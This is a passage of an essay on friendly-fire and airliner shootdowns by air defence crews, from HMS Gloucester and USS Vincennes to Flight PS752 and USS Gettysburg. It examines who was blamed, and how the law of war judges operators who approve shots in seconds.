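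The best-known case for fast human judgement in air defence comes from the Gulf War in February 1991, when the British destroyer HMS Gloucester was protecting Allied ships off Kuwait. A radar contact left the coast and headed towards the ships. American A-6 attack aircraft had been returning over the same area, sometimes with their identification equipment off, and the contact looked about as large and as fast as an A-6. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, who ran the ship's air defence, felt almost at once that it was a missile. He fired well within a minute and a half, and the ship's missiles destroyed the contact, which was an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile.

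The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experienced people decide under pressure, interviewed Riley and tells the story in his book *Sources of Power* (1998). Riley could not say how he had known. He believed the contact had accelerated as it left the coast, but the radar recordings showed no acceleration. Klein's explanation is that the Silkworm flew lower than the A-6s, so radar echoes from the land hid it for longer and it first appeared further out to sea than an aircraft would have. Riley had watched many A-6s return. He noticed that this contact did not fit the pattern, and experienced the mismatch as a feeling that it was moving too fast.

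If Klein is right, Riley met all the conditions for an independent judgement. He had a clue that no computer had pointed out, time to watch the contact, and practice on the real traffic. He did not need to have seen a Silkworm before, because knowing what friendly aircraft normally looked like was enough.

But the explanation came after the event, and nobody can check whether the late appearance caused the feeling. In Klein's own account, a second radar also measured the contact's height before Riley fired, and the low reading gave him an ordinary reason to think it was a missile. People also remember the officer whose hunch was right, while an officer who has the same strong feeling about a returning A-6 may never mention it if he waits, and appears in an accident report if he shoots it down. To separate skill from luck, someone would have to show officers many unlabeled recordings of missiles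 and aircraft and count how often their first impression was correct. The same doubt applies to the Soviet officer who dismissed a missile alarm in 1983.

Even as an example of skill, Riley's case applies only partly to a Patriot console. Riley judged the contact himself and then chose to fire, while a Patriot operator has to find a reason to stop a shot that the computer has already proposed. She could learn the normal pattern of friendly traffic as he did, but only if she stayed in one place long enough and watched tracks from the moment they appeared. If she first looks at a track when the computer labels it hostile, she has missed the early part of the track, which on Klein's account revealed the Silkworm.

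## Who was blamed after mistaken shots: five cases

The critics' third premise is that people blame the operator when a shot is wrong. Riley's shot at the Silkworm was right, so it doesn't test this premise, but four cases between 1988 and 2024 do. In a fifth case, USS Stark never fired, and what followed shows what can happen to officers who hold back. Each inquiry's findings need to be considered separately from the penalties, because investigators can attribute a mistake to someone who then goes unpunished.

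The five cases do not include the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, because a Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have fired the missiles, and a pilot's job differs from that of an operator at an air defence console. Ryan reports the pilot's suspected role in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, but US Central Command had not confirmed it.

### USS Stark, 1987

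On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 of the crew. Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, and called the attack a mistake.

The crew had the jet on their own radar for roughly ten minutes, and the first missile took about two minutes to arrive. The ship fired at neither the jet nor the missiles. Its Phalanx, an automatic gun that destroys missiles at close range, was on standby, and a lookout saw the first Exocet only seconds before it struck. Iraqi jets often flew over the Gulf looking for Iranian tankers, and the officers on duty had not expected this one to attack.

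Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that the rules of engagement had allowed the ship to defend itself. He blamed the captain, Glenn Brindel, and the tactical action officer, Basil Moncrief, who was running the ship's weapons at the time, and recommended a court martial for both. The Navy gave them letters of reprimand instead. Brindel then retired and Moncrief resigned. The ship's second-in-command received a milder letter.

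The penalties went to officers with authority over the weapons, not to the sailors at the radar screens. The penalties also gave other captains in the Gulf a reason to fire sooner, and the results of Malle and colleagues also suggest such a pressure.

### USS Vincennes and USS Sides, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser had Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. Its crew was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, and fired on it about seven minutes later. According to the Navy's inquiry, the captain, Will Rogers, had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

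The computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. But the crew identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter, and several people told Rogers that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One sailor had left his identification equipment set to the range of the airport at Bandar Abbas, and had probably picked up the military code of another aircraft on the ground there. The crew checked an airline timetable but did not find the flight, which was nearly half an hour late. An officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be an airliner, and Rogers acknowledged him. Rogers waited while his crew sent radio warnings, which the pilots did not answer, and fired when the aircraft was about ten miles away.

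Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it. He recommended no punishment. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, proposed a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, but the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, dropped it. The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his period in command and the air defence coordinator a commendation medal. The US government paid compensation under a 1996 settlement with Iran at the International Court of Justice (Iran Times, 2023).

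This partly fits Elish's idea, because the inquiry preserved the technology's reputation and explained the disaster by its users' mistakes. Yet a system that works as designed can still be poorly designed. The ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive height readings on a small screen. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway identified another possible source of confusion. The system had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the wrong aircraft's height. If that happened, the false reports came partly from the interface.

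It is harder to show that the operators got more blame than they deserved, because the government declined to penalise them or the captain.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was following the same airliner. Its captain, David Carlson, saw that the contact was climbing and that it did not react when his crew locked a fire-control radar onto it. He also knew that an F-14 posed little danger to a ship, so he decided it was not a threat. In a 1989 article for *Proceedings*, the magazine of the US Naval Institute, he described his disbelief on learning that the Vincennes meant to fire. He did not object over the radio.

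Carlson's judgement shows that an officer on a simpler ship could reach the right answer in the few minutes available. But the Sides was not fighting gunboats, and Carlson wrote his account after he knew that the aircraft was an airliner. The comparison also concerns minutes rather than the seconds that a Patriot crew may have. Still, it shows that the evidence was available. Rogers and his crew therefore had more than a nominal veto, and the lack of any penalty is harder to defend than it would be for someone without that evidence.

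### Patriot, 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, which Cummings's paper misdates to 2004, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

The computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The jet did not answer the identification challenge, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery's crew believed they were the target and fired in self-defence.

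The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, wrote that the crew had about one minute to decide. That is much longer than the ten seconds Cummings gives for a veto, and it contradicts ARI's unsourced figure for this case. The board found that the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the plane's flight path was about to change. An operator could have prevented the deaths by waiting, without working out what the object was, but waiting would have seemed reckless to a crew who thought a missile was coming at them.

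The board found that the computer's rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the conditions in Iraq. The battery was operating alone because its communications equipment had not arrived, so it lacked the wider picture that a battalion headquarters would have supplied. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had concentrated on general types of threat instead of false alarms. The board also criticised airspace control and the reliability of the Tornado's identification equipment. It accepted that the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

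The F/A-18 pilot may have been killed without anyone deciding to fire. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the battery to make its launchers ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready. On Scharre's account, the officer had real authority over the battery but misunderstood what his order would cause it to do.

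The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and published a summary in 2005. It criticised the identification equipment, which had performed poorly in the war and in earlier exercises, and the weak exchange of information between Patriot and other parts of the air defence network. It also found that the system had operated largely automatically and that crews were trained to trust its software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

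Hawley, whom the Army asked to study the problem after the war, traces that trust to decisions made by Patriot's designers and the Army. The designers automated the system without thinking enough about the job that would be left for its crew. The Army then treated that job as easy, gave it to inexperienced soldiers and trained them in routine drills that rarely called for judgement. Hawley calls the result unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation. If he is right, a crew that accepted a wrong label was doing what the Army had taught it to do.

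The Army did not announce a court martial for anyone in either crew. Neither the British board nor the Defense Science Board treated the operators as the main problem. Elish's conditions would have predicted otherwise, since both accidents got immediate publicity and the crew in the Tornado case seemed to have had a chance to prevent it. One possible reason is that the most obvious fault lay in the classification rules, which investigators could still examine afterward, unlike a wrecked autopilot. The Army also had a practical reason not to blame the soldiers, who had followed its doctrine.

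### Flight PS752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020, a unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 a few minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv. All 176 people on board died. About four hours earlier, Iran had launched ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by American troops. It was expecting a counter-attack but had kept the airspace over Tehran open. The unit was operating a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range air defence system mounted on a single vehicle.

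The crew had moved the vehicle and forgotten to realign its system with north, according to the initial Iranian report, summarised in Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*. Every direction on the display was therefore wrong by 107 degrees, which Iran's final report revised to 105. The airliner was climbing away from an airport to the south-east, but on the screen it seemed to be approaching from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. The operator took it for a cruise missile.

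The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gives a detailed timeline of what followed. A team of public servants with access to classified intelligence wrote it and relied on Iranian reports for the operator's actions. The operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56 and tried to notify a coordination centre 23 seconds later. He received no reply and fired 20 seconds after the attempted call. The missile exploded near the aircraft at 06:14:56, and he fired a second one 13 seconds later.

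The operator therefore had 43 seconds between detection and the first shot. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, had said publicly that he had ten seconds to decide. Even if Hajizadeh meant only the time left after the failed call, the Iranian timeline gives twice as long. The shorter figure makes the operator look less culpable, but it also makes the lack of a reply to him seem less important.

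The coordination centre could have given the operator the independent information he lacked since, as Binnie notes, it had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes before. But the centre's recordings contain no message from the operator, and the Canadian team could not confirm that he had tried to send one. Hajizadeh suggested that the network had been overloaded or jammed. The team found no evidence of jamming but thought an overload was plausible, either because the equipment could not carry enough messages or because the staff could not process them fast enough.

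On Iran's account, the operator classified the aircraft himself and fired without the permission his orders required, so he did more than approve a machine's proposals. The Canadian team knew of nothing that contradicted this and thought it very unlikely that he had authority to fire alone. His superiors were supposed to make the final decision but were bypassed when communication failed. According to Iran Times, he said in his defence that he had tried to get permission and believed an American Tomahawk missile was seconds from hitting Tehran. That could reduce the blame he deserves, but he still had some control over the shot.

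The Canadian team placed much of the responsibility on senior officials, who had put air defences on the highest alert beside an international airport and judged the risk of misidentifying an airliner to be low. They had neither closed the airspace nor warned the airlines. The only precaution that applied to PS752 was that it needed military approval before departure, which it had obtained.

The team's most specific argument is about the nine flights that left the same airport that night before PS752. Four of them left after the time Iran says the vehicle moved. If the radar was already misaligned, those four would also have seemed to come from the wrong direction. If the operator had followed the stated procedure and asked his superiors about them, someone should have noticed the error. Iran answered that the unit had been on standby until five minutes before PS752 took off. The team doubted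 this because Iran was expecting an attack. It concluded that superiors missed several opportunities to correct the error, but it had no record of the conversations and inferred this from the procedure.

Canada is also an interested party, because 55 of its citizens and 30 of its permanent residents were among the dead, and its investigators had no access to the crash site or the Iranian witnesses. In his introduction to the Canadian findings, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau accused Iran's leaders of hiding behind "low-ranking scapegoats". The investigators were more careful, writing that the operator's actions played a key role but would not have led to the disaster if planning and command had worked properly.

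In April 2023, a military court in Tehran convicted ten members of the armed forces. According to Human Rights Watch, the commander of the Tor-M1 received 13 years in prison, ten of them enforceable, and the other nine received one to three years. DW's *Iran jails 10 troops for downing Ukrainian airliner* (2023) gives the commander's sentence as ten years. The court found that the commander had fired two missiles against orders, and it ordered him to pay the victims' families. The authorities did not name him, but Iran Times cites earlier reports that a person in his position would be a lieutenant.

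The sentences support the claim that the person nearest the trigger gets the most blame. They are weaker evidence that he got more than he deserved, because the court kept its evidence secret and he may really have disobeyed a clear order. It is also unclear how far up the chain of command the other nine convictions reached, because the court did not identify those defendants either.

The association of the victims' families rejected the outcome and repeated its call for an impartial international court. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom jointly objected that neither the investigation nor the trial had been impartial or transparent. Human Rights Watch says Iranian authorities harassed victims' relatives and interfered with memorial services.

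The four governments have since taken legal action against Iran itself. In March 2025, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, ruled that it could hear their complaint that Iran had broken the main treaty on civil aviation. The dispute over jurisdiction then went to the International Court of Justice, where the four filed a joint counter-memorial on 27 March 2026, as Fakty's *Збиття літака МАУ* (2026) reports. A ruling on jurisdiction would not decide who was at fault.

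The families have also influenced the rules for future investigations. Under current rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the safety investigation, even if its own forces shot it down. According to the families' association, quoted in Radio Farda's *پیگیری خانوادههای جانباختگان پرواز ۷۵۲ به اصلاح مقررات هوایی بینالمللی انجامید*, an amendment that takes effect in November 2028 will address such conflicts of interest and propose that a country can hand the investigation to another state. This could affect who is blamed, because a government that investigates its own forces can end the inquiry at the operator.

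### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had been attacking the carrier's group with drones and missiles. Both jets' crews survived. The first crew saw a missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second crew accelerated, and the missile fired at them passed one or two aircraft lengths behind.

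The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. The identification equipment and Link 16, a network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, should have prevented the error, but both were unreliable. Link 16 had performed badly for weeks and failed for about three hours earlier that evening, according to Air Force Times. Some of the crew believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the display showed the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly".

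The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had just taken over in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs its weapons, and did not know that the identification equipment was faulty. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also lists problems including reduced radar coverage while a helicopter landed on the cruiser and a fault in the radar of the early-warning aircraft overhead. An operator who knew that the identification equipment was failing could have disregarded a missing reply, which was evidence of an enemy to anyone who thought the equipment was working.

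The captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire. The published accounts of the investigation do not specify how long he had. Forces News cites a general estimate by Tom Sharpe, a former Royal Navy commander, that a crew in the Red Sea may have less than 20 seconds to respond to an air threat. But the US Navy's investigators found that people across the carrier's group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting.

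Some of the evidence came from outside the cruiser. A legal officer with the group noticed symbols for friendly aircraft on a track that others had labelled as a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch then did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. By then the Gettysburg had launched both missiles, within about a minute. An order after the first warning might have been too late for the first jet but could perhaps have prevented the attack on the second. Investigators concluded that the admiral in charge of the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

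In findings the Navy released in December 2025, investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". The War Zone quotes the first word as "responsible", but several other outlets have "reasonable". The phrase is close to the legal test of what a reasonable commander would have done, although a command investigation is not a trial. The investigators also said that action at several levels could have prevented the shooting, and that earlier decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had limited what he could do. His own team could not help him regain an accurate picture of the situation.

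Investigators blamed Hodges most heavily but found some fault throughout the chain of command. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that they criticised people for not raising concerns and for relying too much on the ship's technology. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not taken part in planning the strikes. The official summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises this lack of joint training and does not mention the faulty equipment. Navy officials did tell reporters that the identification problem affected other ships too, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting weaknesses in Aegis since the incident.

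The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote when he signed the investigation that "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group, given the state of its equipment and its crews' proficiency. He thought an accurate assessment would have led people to question what they saw and support each other better. Officers of his rank rarely accept blame this plainly, but the Navy has not disclosed whether he faced any consequences.

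Reports conflict on how Hodges left his post. Air Force Times writes that he "was relieved from his post" in January 2025, which could suggest that the Navy dismissed him. But navies also use "relieve" for an ordinary handover, as the U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) does. The notice quotes both captains and does not mention the shooting. Hodges had been in command since February 2023, nearly two years, which The Washington Times describes as a standard tour.

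Navy officials said at the time that Hodges was leaving on schedule and under regular circumstances, as *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over* (2025) reports. By contrast, when the Navy removed the captain of the Truman after a collision, it openly said it had lost confidence in him. Hodges therefore probably finished his tour. It is unknown whether the Navy reprimanded him or damaged his later career, because it removed names and punishments from the published investigation. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" across all the operators involved, and that he felt no obligation to publish the results, so some operators may have been punished in private.

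### Operators, captains and senior commanders

The two Patriot losses have separate rows in the table below because different people gave the orders.

| Case | Time to decide | Who decided | Where official findings put the fault | Announced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | About ten minutes with the jet on radar | The captain and tactical action officer, who did not fire | Mainly those two officers | Reprimands for both and a milder letter for the second-in-command |
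| Vincennes, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The captain | The crew's misreading of data under stress | None |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | The battery crew | Classification rules, training, communications and identification equipment | None |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Unclear | Possibly nobody, if the launchers fired automatically | Identification, shared information and largely automatic operation | None |
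| PS752, 2020 | 43 seconds to the first missile | The commander of the Tor-M1 | Mainly him, according to Iran; also his superiors, according to Canada | 13 years for him, ten of them enforceable, and one to three years for nine others |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Perhaps under 20 seconds, by an outside estimate | The captain | Mainly the captain, but also people above and below him | Not disclosed |

These cases give little support to a general rule that the operator takes the blame. The PS752 operator was the only person at a console who publicly received a heavy punishment for a wrong shot, and he had fired without clearance. The Gettysburg's captain took most of the official blame, and he had far more authority than an operator with a nominal veto. Investigators of the Patriot losses focused on the system and the training. The Vincennes crew received much of the blame in the official explanation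 but no penalty.

No government in these cases announced a penalty for a named officer above the ship, battery or vehicle involved, even where investigators found that higher-level decisions had contributed. Wikoff admitted a failure, but nobody announced a punishment. Senior commanders seem better protected than the captains and operators at the scene. This is partly to be expected, because it is easier to prove that someone fired a missile than that someone else underestimated a risk months earlier.

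Like Bode and Watts's case studies, these famous cases leave out the crews who correctly stopped a shot, so they cannot show how common each outcome is. Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the 2003 war, nine of them against real missiles, but that count also excludes shots that operators prevented. The Gettysburg's crew tracked a third friendly jet that night and did not fire at it. If somebody recognised it in time, the check worked, but hardly anyone would have heard about it if the first jet had not been lost.

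Whether a mistaken shot becomes public depends on its result as well as the mistake. US Central Command's first announcement about the Gettysburg mentioned only the aircraft that the crew had shot down, and the Navy didn't officially disclose the near miss until almost a year later. If both missiles had missed, there might have been no public investigation. Penalties are also easier to hide than shoot-downs, so junior sailors and soldiers may have been punished in cases where the table's rows show no announced penalty.

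The cases are also hard to compare because different institutions handled them. The US Navy investigated its own captains, a British board examined an American battery that had killed British airmen, and an Iranian military court tried Iranian personnel in secret. The Iranian court, the least transparent of the three, gave an operator the harshest punishment, which fits the suspicion that officials protected his superiors. But that operator had also exceeded his authority most clearly, and one case is not enough to separate the two explanations.

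## What the law asks of a commander who has seconds to decide

Lawyers judge a wrong shot mainly by the rules in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions and protects civilians in wars between states. The United States and Iran have not ratified it, but many of its rules on attacks also bind them as customary law, the unwritten law that states create through practice they regard as legally required. Critics claim that approving a shot makes an operator formally responsible for it. Whether that is legally true depends on what these rules require within a few seconds, who has to follow them, and how much fault a court requires to convict.

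### Verification, precaution and doubt

Article 57 of the Protocol requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. When they choose weapons and methods, they must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, whoever is carrying out the attack must cancel or suspend it. The Protocol counts defensive violence as an attack, so a battery that fires to protect itself has the same duties. For operations at sea and in the air, the article uses a slightly looser phrase, "all reasonable precautions".

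Governments have disagreed about how far down the ranks these duties reach. Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982 with a reservation that limited the duties to officers at battalion level and above, and withdrew the reservation in 2005. An operator who approves a shot helps to decide on the attack, though she did not plan it. She must therefore use her veto to carry out the duty to cancel an attack on civilians.

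The Protocol does not protect an army's own pilots. It defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", so a crew that mistakenly shoots down a friendly jet has probably not breached the duty to verify, however careless it was. Only military discipline and national law cover the Patriot losses and the Gettysburg's shot. Shooting down an airliner can breach the Protocol's rules if there is an armed conflict.

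If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat him as one. Article 52 adds a similar presumption for normally civilian places such as schools and houses. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. Almost every radar track leaves some doubt, and a battery that waited for certainty would seldom fire. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It added that the presumption does not override the commander's duty to protect his own troops. This reading helps an air defence crew that believes a missile is coming at it, but it weakens the protection of civilians when crews are most likely to panic.

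States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time. Suppose it takes one battery 3 seconds to repeat the identification challenge, 5 to compare a track with the civilian air corridors, 20 to call battalion headquarters and 90 to get an answer from air traffic control. An operator with three minutes can make all four checks and normally should. With ten seconds she can make only the first two, and with four seconds only the first.

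International law professor Oona Hathaway and investigative journalist Azmat Khan argue in *"Mistakes" in War* (2024) that nothing in the law gives an attacker more latitude because a target is urgent. If they are right, urgency limits which checks a commander can make but does not lower the standard for those checks.

The commander who set up the battery had more time. The day before, he could have arranged a direct line to air traffic control, which might have cut the 90 seconds to 8. The duty to verify also applies to people who plan attacks, so a check that was impossible for the operator may have been feasible for the commander.

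### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge a commander's decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. This test comes from the Hostage case, a trial of German generals at Nuremberg that ended in 1948. One of them, Lothar Rendulic, had retreated through northern Norway in late 1944. He feared that Soviet forces would pursue him, so he ordered his troops to remove the population of Finnmark and destroy its houses.

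The large-scale pursuit never came. The judges accepted that the destruction could look unnecessary in retrospect, but they acquitted Rendulic on this charge because they judged the situation as it had appeared to him. They held that a commander who had considered the facts and the possibilities was not a criminal, "even though the conclusion reached may have been faulty". They convicted him of other crimes. Rendulic had much longer to decide than an air defence operator has, so the ruling excuses decisions made in uncertainty but does not address time pressure. It also relies heavily on the commander's honesty, which does not rule out carelessness.

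The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a more demanding test in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. The judges asked whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. They similarly held that nobody may attack a person if it is not reasonable to believe, given the circumstances and the information available, that he is a combatant. Under this test, a commander who honestly believes a label can still be at fault if he ignored evidence against it.

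The phrase "reasonable military commander" appears in a committee's 2000 report to the tribunal's prosecutor about NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. A human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage against civilian deaths differently, so the committee used the phrase to decide whose values should count. The report was advice rather than a judgment, and it recommended against investigating any NATO attack.

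Two of the incidents the committee examined resemble the operator's position. In one, a NATO aircrew guided a bomb at a railway bridge as a train approached, and the bomb hit the train. The committee thought the person guiding it probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, and found no basis for investigating the first bomb. The crew then dropped a second, which also hit the train. According to Hathaway and Khan, ten people died, and the committee was divided over whether the second attack was reckless. The committee's different responses to the two bombs suggest that having only a few seconds to react can excuse a first mistake but is a weaker excuse once someone has seen its result.

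In the other incident, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a Yugoslav military supply office. The committee held that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. An operator given a wrong label by a computer could make much the same argument.

The standard does not depend on the outcome. Suppose two operators see identical tracks, make the same checks and approve the shot, but one destroys a missile and the other an airliner. If the first decision was reasonable, so was the second. Investigators may find this hard to accept when they have to explain the death of everyone on board, because evidence that nobody would have noticed after a successful shot now looks like an obvious warning.

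"Available" is harder to define. The Revolutionary Guard as an organisation had access to the take-off clearance for Flight PS752, but on Iran's account the operator did not, because he could not reach the coordination centre. A test limited to what the operator had in front of him would make mistakes easier to excuse when the communications network is poor, while a test covering everything his force knew would make him answerable for a network he did not build. The better reading seems to be that each person is responsible for the information within his own reach, and that the officers who ran the network are responsible for what the operator could not get.

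### Four levels of fault

An unreasonable decision can break the law of war without being a crime. Hathaway and Khan use the four levels of fault in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law. A person who shoots down an airliner acts purposely if she wants to kill the passengers, and knowingly if she is practically certain that they will die. She acts recklessly if she is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the aircraft is an airliner but fires anyway. She acts negligently if she should have been aware of that risk but was not.

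Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge for criminal responsibility. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it means the person lacked the state of mind the crime requires. The relevant war crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Someone who believes she is firing at a missile does not intend to attack civilians, even if her belief is unreasonable.

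In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller gives the example of a soldier who attacks a Red Cross ambulance because he mistakes it for an enemy tank. If the mistake is honest, the soldier cannot be convicted of a war crime, even if he was grossly negligent.

A lower chamber of the ICC once read the Rome Statute's requirement of intent and knowledge to cover people who are aware of a risk and accept it. The ICC later rejected that reading. The Statute's negotiators had considered including recklessness and left it out.

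In *Galić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal went further and held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", while negligence is not enough. Hathaway and Khan argue that this remains the better account of customary law. They think the ICC's standard is stricter because the court handles only the gravest crimes and steps in only when national courts fail to act. Article 10 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, also leaves the rest of international law untouched. Other scholars treat the statute as the guide for all courts.

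The legal scholar Jens Ohlin objects to the broader standard. A commander who lawfully bombs an arms factory may know that some civilians will die. Ohlin argues that if knowing this counts as intending their deaths, every such lawful attack becomes a deliberate attack on civilians. He would prefer a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that lawful collateral damage and reckless intent are different issues. Ohlin's objection also seems weaker for a misidentified airliner, because there is no military target whose value could justify the deaths.

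Having only seconds to decide helps the defendant, even under the recklessness standard. The lawyer Alex Whiting describes the typical reckless commander as one who had time to reflect but did not care whether his targets were military or civilian. An operator with ten seconds has hardly any time to reflect, and the prosecution would have to prove what she was thinking during those seconds.

### Milanovic on honest mistakes

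The legal scholar Marko Milanovic wrote about mistaken lethal force a week after the loss of PS752. As Hathaway and Khan summarise his argument, the law of war appears to excuse a mistake only if it is honest and reasonable. A state is responsible for an honest but unreasonable mistake because it breaks the rules on precautions. If an honest mistake is reasonable and the attacker took the required precautions, it breaks no rule, and states often respond with a voluntary payment that admits no liability.

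Milanovic considers the bombing of the Chinese embassy an honest mistake but probably not a reasonable one, because NATO could have taken plenty of precautions to avoid it. This is consistent with the committee's view that the aircrew bore no responsibility, since NATO had up-to-date maps and should have doubted the target, while the crew had no reason to doubt it.

He applies the same test to PS752. He argues that Iran's mistake, even if honest, was not reasonable, and that Iran was responsible for violating the victims' human rights. He relies on human rights law because he thinks Iran was not in an armed conflict with the states concerned.

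Hathaway and Khan note that his test is close to a negligence standard and may not be meant for criminal trials. This means the operator's country can break international law through her shot even if she commits no international crime.

### The judgment on Flight MH17

A Dutch court seemed to take a harsher view of mistakes in the case of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. A Russian-made Buk air defence missile brought the airliner down over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. In November 2022, the court sentenced three men to life imprisonment in their absence and acquitted a fourth, and nobody appealed. The three must also pay the victims' relatives a total of 16 million euros, according to Just Security's *Dutch Court in Life Sentences Russia Had Overall Control of Forces*.

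The District Court of The Hague accepted that the crew that shot down flight MH17 apparently thought they were firing at a military aircraft (*Summary of the day in court*, 2022). It still found intent and premeditation to kill whoever was on board, because firing a Buk missile takes deliberate steps by trained people and anyone aboard an aircraft it hits is unlikely to survive. The presiding judge said that "such an error did not change the intent", as quoted in PBS's *Dutch court convicts 3 for 2014 downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine*.

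This is because the court tried the men under ordinary Dutch criminal law, under which a man who kills his neighbour after mistaking him for his brother is still guilty of murder. Members of a state's armed forces, however, may lawfully kill enemy combatants in an armed conflict. If one of them honestly mistakes an airliner for a military aircraft, the act he intends is lawful.

Van Oosten and Moerdijk (2023) report in *The MH17-judgment* that the court examined this protection, which they call combat immunity, and held that the defendants did not have it. Russia denied that these separatists belonged to its forces, and the accused did not claim to be Russian soldiers. An American or British operator would normally have the protection, so the judgment does not show that she would be guilty of murder for the same mistake.

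The court did not convict the person who pressed the button, and nobody has publicly established who was in the launch crew. The three convicted men had helped bring the launcher from Russia and position it for the shot, a role the court considered essential. Their convictions show that a court can punish people for making a shot possible even if it has not identified the operator.

Soon after the crash, lawyers had disagreed about whether shooting down the aircraft was a war crime. Hathaway and Khan report that Heller thought it was murder but not a war crime if the separatists honestly believed the aircraft was military. William Burke-White thought it would be a war crime if they had skipped the basic steps for telling an airliner from a transport plane. The verdict is compatible with both views because the court did not need to decide whether there had been a war crime.

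### Commanders and military courts

The ICC can also convict a military commander for crimes by forces under his effective control. Under Article 28, he is responsible if he knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes and did not take the necessary and reasonable measures against those crimes. "Should have known" is a lower standard than intent, and Hathaway and Khan compare it to negligence.

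But command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime. If the operator is innocent because she made an honest mistake, her commander had no crime to prevent. The computer cannot be the guilty subordinate either, because, as Heller notes, nearly all scholars accept that the doctrine does not apply to machines.

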